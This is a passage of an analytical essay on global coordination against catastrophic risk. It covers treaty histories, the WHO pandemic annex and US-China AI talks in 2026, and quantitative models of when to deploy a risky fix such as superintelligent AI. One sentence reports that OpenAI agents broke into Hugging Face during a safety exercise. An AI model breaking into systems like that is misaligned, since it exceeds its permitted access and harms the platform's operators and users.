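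| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945: first use of atomic bombs | 1958: Irish proposal at the UN | July 1968 | March 1970 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925: Geneva Protocol bans use in war | 1968: British proposal | April 1972 | March 1975 | 47 | 3.0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915: chlorine attack at Ypres | 1980: working group in Geneva | January 1993 | April 1997 | 78 | 4.3 |
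| Montreal Protocol | 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | 1982: first UN talks | September 1987 | January 1989 | 13 | 1.3 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2020: COVID-19 emergency | December 2021: decision to negotiate | May 2025 | Not in force in November 2026 | 5 | Unknown |

The gap between danger and agreement ranges from 5 to 78 years. For most of that time, governments were not negotiating. For much of the twentieth century, for example, they banned the use of chemical weapons but kept stockpiles in case an enemy used them first. Agreement came 3 to 13 years after a serious treaty effort began. The four treaties now in force took roughly 7 to 17 years to go from first effort to legal force.

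Verification may explain part of the difference. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention within four years of the British proposal, but they left out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 13 years and has detailed rules on declarations, inspections and the destruction of stockpiles. The end of the Cold War also helped negotiators conclude it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification. Still, it fits the general pattern that governments can agree on a rule quickly but need longer to agree on how to check compliance.

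Treaties often take years after entering into force to have their full effect. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. International inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then had to give them wider powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread.

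Averaging the figures in the table would not give a typical time for coordination. The starting dates are debatable. Dating the recognition of pandemic danger from the 1918 influenza, for example, would give 107 years instead of 5. More seriously, the table includes only agreements that governments concluded. It omits the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which failed, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Such efforts have no completion time to include in an average, but leaving them out makes coordination look faster than it is.

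The table also leaves out quick successes such as the convention adopted after Chernobyl. A better way to estimate how long a new agreement will take is to look at cases that are similar in how many countries must agree, whether the rules require inspections, and whether a suitable institution already exists.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Many treaties enter into force and then do little. The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which combined earlier evaluations of treaties from many fields and reached the conclusion in its title. According to the study leader's account for Democracy Without Borders, the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that put a number on a treaty's effects. They pooled the results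 of the 82 better studies statistically.

(*Lessons for COP30* describes this as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. That is roughly how many treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of only a small part of them.)

Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and consistently had the effects governments intended. This is probably because the benefits of trade come soon and go to the countries that take part, and a country that breaks the rules can expect its partners to retaliate. But every country benefits from protection against a global catastrophe, whether or not it contributes.

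Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve treaties' results in other fields, including the environment, human rights and security. The paper's summary lists treaties with enforcement mechanisms among the exceptions to the general failure. Poirier and Hoffman are more cautious in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, where they tell policymakers that such mechanisms "could lead" to more effective treaties. The cautious version seems better supported. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to follow. If so, adding it to a treaty they intend to break would achieve less than the comparison suggests, and they might refuse to sign.

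Hoffman and colleagues also found that when treaties work, they do so mostly by changing what governments regard as normal, and less through slower legal processes. If that is right, some of the benefits may come during the negotiations or soon after signature, before a treaty has legal force, and the right-hand column of the table would overstate the wait for them.

There are good reasons not to apply the study's general conclusion directly to catastrophic risk. Most evaluations compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, or the same country before and after joining. This works reasonably well for trade or child labour, but badly for a treaty that nearly every country has joined, because hardly any are left to compare with. It also misses effects on countries that haven't joined, such as when a company stops making CFCs everywhere because its largest markets have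 banned them.

A treaty's effect is even harder to measure when it aims to prevent a rare disaster. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty has halved the yearly chance of nuclear war, we couldn't tell from 80 years without one. The absence of measured benefits is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of treaty than against one on fisheries. But it isn't evidence in the treaty's favour either, and the record suggests starting with a low estimate of efficacy for a treaty with no means of enforcement. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, is consistent with this because its trade restrictions provide a means of enforcement.

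### Slow and fast building in 2026

The 2026 negotiations to complete the WHO Pandemic Agreement and that year's dialogue on AI between the United States and China show why some kinds of coordination take much longer than others.

At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, the World Health Organization's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits. Under the annex, countries that detect a new virus would supply samples and genetic data and get access to vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

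The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was supposed to be ready in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. Member states now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries will have to ratify the agreement before it enters into force. The United States, which left the WHO, is not taking part.

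The delay is partly due to the stakes, not just bad will. The annex would be legally binding, and it would decide who gets scarce vaccines in an emergency, which was one of the most bitter disputes of the COVID-19 pandemic. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September round as calm, with some delegations saying that there was no reason to rush given the stakes. Taking more time makes sense if a careful text is more likely to last, but less sense if the next pandemic arrives before the text is agreed.

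The US-China dialogue has moved much faster. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed until Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026. There they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September they agreed to add a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

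That is a lot of agreement in six months, but most of the difficult details are still open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September summit, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The analyst Paul Triolo, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

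So the two countries now have a forum and at least some shared knowledge of the danger. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, which gave both governments a concrete example of what they might need to report. Bessent also expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That could add to their shared knowledge and might eventually help with verification. The incident channel would provide part of an emergency capacity by letting each side warn the other, but it would not commit either side to act on a warning.

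The agreed rule on military AI is still vague. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first applies it to "any military decisions" that an AI makes and then only to major military operations. These are very different rules, because an air-defence system may have to make hundreds of small decisions faster than a person can. Neither government has announced a way to verify compliance either. An outside observer can count missiles but would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or just pressed a button.

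Enforcement is also missing, and may be for some time. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in Shenzhen Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. But China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes limits harder to accept.

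The channel could still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still fierce rivals. A warning system needs much less trust than a limit on weapons, because each side benefits from knowing that an attack was an accident. But a hotline mainly reduces the danger of misunderstandings, which is only part of the danger from AI.

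Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It is a domestic arrangement and does not legally bind its signatories. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These supply some rules and the beginnings of verification, which the US-China dialogue lacks. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors may see and whether they can publish it.

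The accord was quick to conclude because it needed only seven signatures and no vote in Congress. Because Congress didn't vote on it, a company can also abandon it without breaking any law. Bad publicity or pressure from the White House might still deter a signatory from leaving, but neither would make an American company that never signed, or any company in China, follow the accord.

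## Comparing the two routes by efficacy, arrival time and the risk of the fix itself

A vaccine and a treaty have little in common, but the same sum can measure both. Over a fixed period, the cumulative hazard has three parts: the exposure before the remedy arrives, the step risk of introducing it, and the exposure that remains afterwards. Suppose the period lasts N years and the background hazard is h a year. The remedy arrives in year T with efficacy E, and introducing it carries a step risk r. Then

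H = hT − ln(1 − r) + (1 − E)h(N − T)

The middle term converts the step risk from a probability into a cumulative hazard, so that it adds correctly to the other two. This hardly changes the number when the risk is small. For example, a step risk of 4% becomes 0.041. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a more detailed sum of the same kind for AI, in which both state risk and step risk change as the AI becomes more capable.

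### A fix against institutions

All the numbers in this example are invented. The background hazard is 0.2% a year for 100 years, as before. A technological fix arrives after 20 years and removes 90% of the hazard, but introducing it carries a 4% chance of catastrophe. Institutions are ready after 40 years and remove 60% of the hazard, and introducing them carries no such risk.

| | Fix | Institutions |
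|---|---|---|
| Exposure before arrival | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Step risk, as cumulative hazard | 0.041 | 0 |
| Exposure afterwards | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 9.2% | 12.0% |

With neither, the chance would be 18.1%.

The hazard each remedy removes is its efficacy times the hazard of the years left when it arrives. The fix removes 0.9 × 0.002 × 80 = 0.144, and the institutions remove 0.6 × 0.002 × 60 = 0.072. The fix is therefore better as long as its step risk adds less hazard than the difference of 0.072, which corresponds to a probability of about 6.9%. Above that, institutions give the lower total hazard, even though they take twice as long to arrive and remove half as much.

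Assuming that the institutions carry no step risk favors them. If setting them up carried a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, and we counted that as equally bad, their total risk would rise to 12.9%. The fix would then be the better choice if its own step risk were no more than 7.9%.

Using average efficacies is slightly inexact. If institutions had a 60% chance of removing the whole hazard and a 40% chance of removing none of it, the result would be 11.9% instead of 12.0%. The error is small because the hazard rates are low.

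The length of the period matters more. The fix's step risk falls entirely in year 20, while its protection builds up over the years that follow. Over the first 40 years, the chance of catastrophe is 8.1% with the fix and 7.7% with no remedy. The fix does worse than the institutions if the period is shorter than about 48 years. A government that plans one or two decades ahead could therefore reject a fix that is clearly worth having over a century.

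### Institutions that make the fix safer

In that example the institutions were an alternative to the fix. Suppose instead that they don't reduce the background hazard and only make the fix safer to introduce, for example through agreed tests and rules on who may release it. The step risk is 10% without the institutions and 2% with them. As before, the fix is available from year 20 and the institutions are ready in year 40.

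Introducing the fix in year 20 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.040 + 0.105 + 0.016 = 0.161, or a 14.9% chance of catastrophe. Waiting until year 40 gives 0.080 + 0.020 + 0.012 = 0.112, or 10.6%, so it is now better to wait.

Waiting 20 years for protection that would remove 90% of the hazard adds 20 × 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.036 to the risk, while the safer introduction lowers it by 0.085. The added risk grows in proportion to the background hazard but the reduction does not, so waiting becomes the worse choice once the background hazard exceeds 0.085 / 18, or about 0.47% a year. At 0.2% a year, the reduction would offset the risk added by a wait of up to 47 years, until about year 67.

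These results depend on the fix being very dangerous without preparation. If its step risk started at only 4% and the institutions halved it to 2%, waiting until year 40 would raise the total risk from 9.2% to 10.6%.

The institutions may also not be ready by year 40. If humanity then introduces the fix anyway, still with a 10% step risk, the total risk is 17.9%, almost as bad as never having the fix. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the institutions have at least a 41% chance of being ready on time. An existing body that needs only new rules might well meet that threshold, but a new treaty with inspections, due by a fixed date, might not.

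### When to stop waiting

Safety may also improve a little every year, with no single date when the institutions become ready. The question is then when to stop improving the fix and introduce it.

Let a(t) be the chance that an introduction in year t goes well, so a = 1 − r. The chance of reaching year t without a catastrophe is e^(−ht). If the fix removes all later hazard, the overall chance of success is

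V(t) = a(t) × e^(−ht)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The rate of change of V is (a′ − ha) × e^(−ht), where a′ is the yearly gain in a, so V increases as long as

a′ / a > h

Humanity should therefore wait while the relative yearly gain in safety exceeds the background hazard, and stop waiting when the two are equal. Binder (2021) proposed this rule for deciding when to deploy superintelligent AI. Gan uses a similar condition for the value of a month's delay and credits it to Binder and Bostrom.

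Suppose the step risk falls at a steady rate of d a year. The yearly gain a′ is then d × r, and the rule gives a stopping point of

r* = h / (h + d)

With a step risk that falls by 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, r* is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. A step risk that starts at 10% would take about 23 years to fall to that level. The 0.1% figure is familiar from the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, which used it for human extinction. According to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a question on an online forum, it was an upper-bound modelling assumption rather than a measurement.

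Faster safety research does not always lengthen the best waiting time. The next table assumes a step risk of 10% today, a background hazard of 0.2% a year and a fix that removes all later hazard.

| Yearly fall in step risk | Best wait | Step risk on introduction | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 19 years | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 16 years | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 12 years | 1.0% | 3.3% |
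| 50% | 6 years | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Long waits are justified only when research progresses at a moderate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting only adds exposure, and if it is very productive, a few years are enough. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports the same pattern in Bostrom's newer model.

An actor who faces more danger than humanity as a whole should stop waiting sooner if it wants to minimize its own risk. Imagine a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a rival, while the hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year. If the step risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the government would stop waiting at about 9%, after one year instead of 23. This would raise the total risk to humanity from 3.3% to 9.2%. The government could make this choice even if it were careful and agreed with everyone else about how dangerous the technology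 is. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to individuals. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe.

Because stopping points differ, a new safety technique can lead a threatened government to act sooner. If the step risk is 12% and somebody publishes a method that cuts it to 8%, that government will act at once. Otherwise, it would have acted about three years later at a 9% risk. Acting sooner is therefore slightly safer, unless those three years would have been enough to agree on a stricter standard for everyone, in which case it is worse.

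The rule compares each year only with the next, so it can mislead when safety is likely to improve in jumps. In the earlier example, the step risk stayed at 10% from year 20 until the institutions arrived in year 40 and cut it to 2%. Waiting one more year brought no gain before then, so a government following the rule would have introduced the fix in year 20 and accepted a total risk of 14.9%, instead of 10.6% if it had waited for the institutions. In such cases, a government has to compare the total risk for each possible introduction date.

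A stranger implication is that, if the background hazard never falls below some fixed rate, humanity should eventually introduce the fix however dangerous it is. A constant hazard makes eventual catastrophe certain, so even a 5% chance of permanent safety is better than none. But this assumes that the fix is perfect and that nothing else will ever reduce the hazard, which excludes the institutions discussed above and models in which growing wealth itself reduces the hazard. Over a fixed period, a fix that removes only a fraction E of the hazard gives less reason to hurry, and the rule becomes a′/a > E × h. If E is 50%, the stopping point in the example falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

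*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives rough numbers for superintelligent AI. It assumes a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if such an AI were created immediately, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, it puts the state risks at about 0.003% a year, so if these were the only risks of waiting, delay would be an easy choice. Other new technologies are a more serious reason to hurry, because they carry a risk of about 8% over the century, mostly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers.

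Spread evenly, that 8% is less than 0.1% a year, still far below the gain from a year of research. Binder's rule would then have humanity wait the full 50 years, until the risk from AI had gone. But the straight-line fall in risk is a guess, which assumes that a growing number of researchers will make up for the easy discoveries running out. If each year instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year's gain would be the same, but humanity would stop waiting once the risk had fallen to about 4%, after more than 120 years. Neither version allows for research stalling after a decade. If that happened, humanity should stop waiting soon afterwards.

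### What one year of speed-up can save

In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) approached the same trade-off from the other end, working out how much more dangerous AI could be before the added risk cancelled the gain from its arriving a year sooner. He did this for the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which was deciding what kinds of science to fund.

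His inputs came from a survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answer for human extinction from any cause was 19%. For particular causes, the medians included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars and 2% for an engineered pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected several cognitive biases to have affected the rest.

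The survey still became very influential. The *Database of existential risk estimates* suggests that most of its readers had come across the survey's figures, and its compiler believed they had played a part in his change of career.

Beckstead subtracted the 5 points for AI from the 19 and spread the other 14 evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. He assumed that a safely developed AI would make all the other risks negligible, so getting it a year sooner would avoid 14 / 85, or about 0.16 percentage points, of risk. A year of speed-up would therefore reduce total risk unless it raised the AI risk by more than 3.3% of its initial value, from 5% to about 5.16%.

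Since readers might disagree with the survey, he repeated the calculation for different ratios of AI risk to all other risk. The table shows how much AI risk would have to rise, relative to its initial value, to cancel the benefit.

| AI risk ÷ all other risk | 1 year sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 58.8% | 117.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.9% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| 0.36 (2008 survey) | 3.3% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
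| 1 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Beckstead did not estimate how much a speed-up would add to the AI risk, because he could not think of a simple and reasonable way to do it. He gave an example instead. If it would take 20 more years of research to halve the risk, from 5% to 2.5%, each year would lower it by 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than the 0.16 points by which a speed-up would lower the risk from other dangers, so on average a speed-up would make the world safer.

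Beckstead warned that the analysis would be more complicated if the risk differed from year to year, and here the differences are enough to change the answer. If research halves the risk every 20 years at a steady rate, losing one year leaves the risk 3.5% higher than it would have been. That is slightly above the break-even of 3.3%, so the speed-up would do slightly more harm than good. It would be beneficial if the halving time were longer than about 21 years. Beckstead's conclusion that the net effect was unclear seems right.

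His list of limitations is long, and some could reverse the result on their own. The other risks will not arrive evenly over time, and most come from technologies that do not exist yet, so the order of arrival matters. If AI is due in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 does not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI was going to come first anyway. Bringing AI forward so that it arrives before another dangerous technology could reduce the risk a great deal. AI may also leave some dangers in place. He thought it might make biological weapons much less threatening while nuclear weapons remained very destructive.

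The value of preparation is just as uncertain. Early safety research may be wasted because nobody yet knows what the AI will look like, or it may be the most useful because the easiest problems get solved first. The survey's 5% for AI must depend on what participants assumed about when AI would arrive and how much preparation there would be, but the survey did not ask them. The same research may also bring AI forward by more years if AI is already close than if it is a century away.

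The calculation covers only extinction, so it leaves out lesser catastrophes and any benefits of AI other than safety. It also leaves out who builds the AI. Speed can change which country or company builds it first and how peaceful the world is at the time. Speed can also change how much computing power is available for the first advanced systems, which affects how powerful they are from the start.

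The inputs are now mainly of historical interest. More than a third of the danger that AI was supposed to remove came from nanotechnology: 5 percentage points from nanotechnology weapons and half a point from nanotechnology accidents. Leaving out both lowers the break-even from 3.3% to 2.0%. *Is it so much to ask*, an EA Forum post on the lack of reliable risk estimates, describes the 2008 results as more reasonable than some later ones but out of date.

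*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two later sets of estimates. In March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 points from AI. Ord's 2020 estimate was about 16.7%, with about 10 points from AI. The totals are far apart, but AI makes up most of the risk in both. Using Beckstead's 85 years, the break-even is about 0.8% per year of speed-up in both cases, a quarter of his figure. Speeding up would then be harmful if safety research could halve the AI risk in less than about 88 years.

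### The inputs that decide the answer

The first example, which gives 9.2% for the fix and 12.0% for institutions, shows which inputs need to be accurate. The table shows how far each number would have to change, on its own, to make the two remedies equally good.

| Input | Assumed | Equal at |
|---|---|---|
| Step risk of the fix | 4% | 6.9% |
| Background hazard per year | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| Efficacy of the fix | 90% | 71% |
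| Arrival of the fix | Year 20 | Year 37 |
| Efficacy of the institutions | 60% | 86% |
| Arrival of the institutions | Year 40 | Year 14 |

The technological fix could arrive 17 years late and still be the better choice. Institutions would be preferable only if they were ready in 14 years or worked much better than most treaties have. These numbers are uncertain, but trials, comparable projects and past negotiations provide some evidence about them. Changing either the step risk or the background hazard by less than a factor of two would reverse the answer, and published estimates of both differ by much more than that.

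Estimates of the background hazard, extinction from causes other than AI, work out to about 0.16% a year in the 2008 survey, 0.09% for Ord and 0.03% for Metaculus. The break-even is 0.11%, so someone who believed the survey would choose the fix, while someone who believed Ord or Metaculus would choose the institutions, even if they agreed about everything else.

The choice also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. For disasters that kill at least a billion people, the 2008 participants' median estimates were 30% for all wars and 10% for an engineered pandemic. Together these come to about 0.5% a year, several times the rate for extinction. In the example where institutions make the fix safer, waiting stopped being worthwhile at 0.47% a year. Someone who would wait if only extinction counted might therefore decide not to wait if any disaster on that scale counted. This holds only if the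 fix would prevent wars as well as pandemics, which would be difficult for any technology.

Estimates of the step risk vary at least as widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, on opposite sides of the 6.9% break-even. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 5th percentile of forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. These estimates also include the danger of living with AI for decades, so they are only a rough guide to the step risk of introducing it.

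Past accuracy does not show which forecasters to believe. The tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people who had predicted near-term events well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have shown only that it was better at forecasting three years ahead.

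The least known input is how quickly preparation lowers the step risk. For AI, Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so models that need this number have to infer it from somebody's judgment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers it from a judgment about how much a 12-month pause would reduce the risk. Across the range of judgments the paper considers, the estimated productivity varies between 0.060 and 0.117 a month, and the chance of catastrophe under one of its policies varies between 43% and 58%.

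## The argument that faster progress lowers total risk

Beckstead's calculation assumed that AI arrives a year sooner while other dangers stay the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what happens to total risk if every technology arrives sooner, including both weapons and vaccines. They conclude that faster progress usually makes it less likely that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if the hazard rate is higher for some decades.

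The idea began in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, in which faster growth raised the risk at first but improved humanity's chances in the long run. In *Securing posterity*, a popular version published in Works in Progress, he warned that a stagnating world would remain at high risk until a nuclear war or environmental catastrophe ended it. His joint paper with Trammell uses a simpler model, and the figures below come from its December 2024 version. In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive, and possibly high.

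### Less time at each level of technology

Suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. One level may include both the ability to engineer a virus and the ability to detect it early, and δ(A) is the hazard rate that results from everything at that level together. The cumulative hazard is the sum of δ over time:

H = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt

If technology never goes backwards, humanity passes through each level exactly once, so we can add up the hazard level by level instead of year by year. A small advance dA takes dA / Ȧ years, where Ȧ is the speed of progress at that level. Therefore

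H = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / Ȧ) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator. Twice the speed means half the time at each level, and so half the hazard.

In a hypothetical example, technology passes through three stages that each last 50 years at the present pace. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 0.3% in the second and 0.05% in the third, and after that the world is safe. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.225, which gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. At double speed, each stage lasts 25 years, so H falls to 0.1125 and the chance of catastrophe to 11%.

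People living through the acceleration might well think it a mistake. The hazard would triple after 25 years instead of 50, and the chance of a catastrophe in the first 50 years would be 9.5% instead of 4.9%. The benefit comes later, when the slower world is still in the dangerous middle stage. In slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. People who worry about the distant future have usually argued the opposite.

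In this model, stopping technological progress for good eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard rate then stays constant forever. Returning to an earlier level of technology doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and with enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

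If later technology never makes the world safe, H is infinite at any ordinary pace of progress, so catastrophe is already certain and a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might even make survival possible. For example, if the hazard rate is 1/A and technology, A, grows as 1 + t, H is infinite, but if A grows as (1 + t)², H is only 1.

The result does not apply to a temporary boom. If technology rises above its usual path for a few years and then returns to it, humanity spends those years at a different level of technology but does not get through the dangerous levels any sooner. Total risk rises if that level is more dangerous than the usual one.

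### Why a richer world might buy more safety

Nothing so far suggests that the hazard will ever fall. If technology has raised it for 80 years, expecting more technology to lower it looks like wishful thinking, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that in the simple model it would be a "blind hope". They still expect the hazard to fall eventually, because of wealth.

In economics, the environmental Kuznets curve is a pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. In an existential risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate would rise and fall in the same way. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income. People in richer societies gain less from another car or holiday and have more to lose by dying.

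To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let A also stand for the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale. At a given x, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. They also assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could lower the hazard by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. If β were not larger, nothing short of consumption falling to zero would prevent a catastrophe in the end.

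A planner then chooses x to get the most welfare over time, discounting the future. How much safety the planner buys depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ, so by 2 if γ is 1 and by 2.8 if γ is 1.5. Once the planner has started to make sacrifices, the best x is the one at which a 1% rise in consumption is worth exactly as much as the danger it adds:

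C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

Here v is the value of civilization's future. If γ is above 1, the welfare that consumption can provide has a ceiling, so v levels off. The left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer, and the hazard rate has to shrink with it. With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Cumulative hazard | Chance of lasting survival |
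|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a positive level | Infinite | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Infinite | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Finite | Above zero |

Survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that it does and use 1.5 as a central estimate. That evidence comes from things like how people save and how much they work, so applying it to human extinction is a considerable stretch.

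Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts the present 75 years later. Potential consumption grows by 2% a year. Today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. It rises to a peak of just under 0.2% around 2049, then declines. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today.

Suppose technology in every field jumped ten years ahead today. This would remove the next ten years from the hazard curve, lowering H by 0.011 and raising the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a modest gain for such a large jump. Halving the hazard for the next 18 years would raise survival by as much, and a 1.1% step risk from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

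The simulated time of perils is also very long. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative hazard comes before the hazard rate peaks. The rate then declines slowly, in the long run by only 0.4% a year, and even this requires people to give up a growing share of their potential consumption. The share they keep has to halve about every 58 years, although their actual consumption still grows by 0.8% a year.

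For comparison, Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, about a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it omits the cost of regulation and of safety measures with other aims. The estimate would have to be far too low to change the comparison. However, the planner in their model spends nothing on safety until the peak, which they admit is unappealing.

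A planner who expects a richer future also has more to protect, and so may accept less danger today. But growth can be too slow for survival to be possible. With the simulation's values for α, β and γ, technology that grew only as a power of time, t^k, would make survival possible only if k were above 5, so linear progress would not be enough even if it continued forever.

### Safety that improves with the calendar

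Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide the best counterexample to their own argument. Suppose that the hazard rate is

δ = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first factor is technology, which grows faster when k is larger and makes the world more dangerous. The second factor represents policies and protective tools that get better every year at a pace that faster research cannot change. Adding up the hazard gives

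H = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1 / (1 − k)

if k is below 1, and infinity otherwise.

| k | Technology | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stands still | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | Grows slowly | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | Grows almost linearly | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Grows linearly or faster | Infinite | 0% |

(The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between the rows means anything.)

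Stagnation was fatal before, but it is now the safest choice because safety keeps improving while technology stands still. Each year of waiting is therefore less dangerous than the last. Accelerating technology brings capabilities forward into the early years, when protection is weakest.

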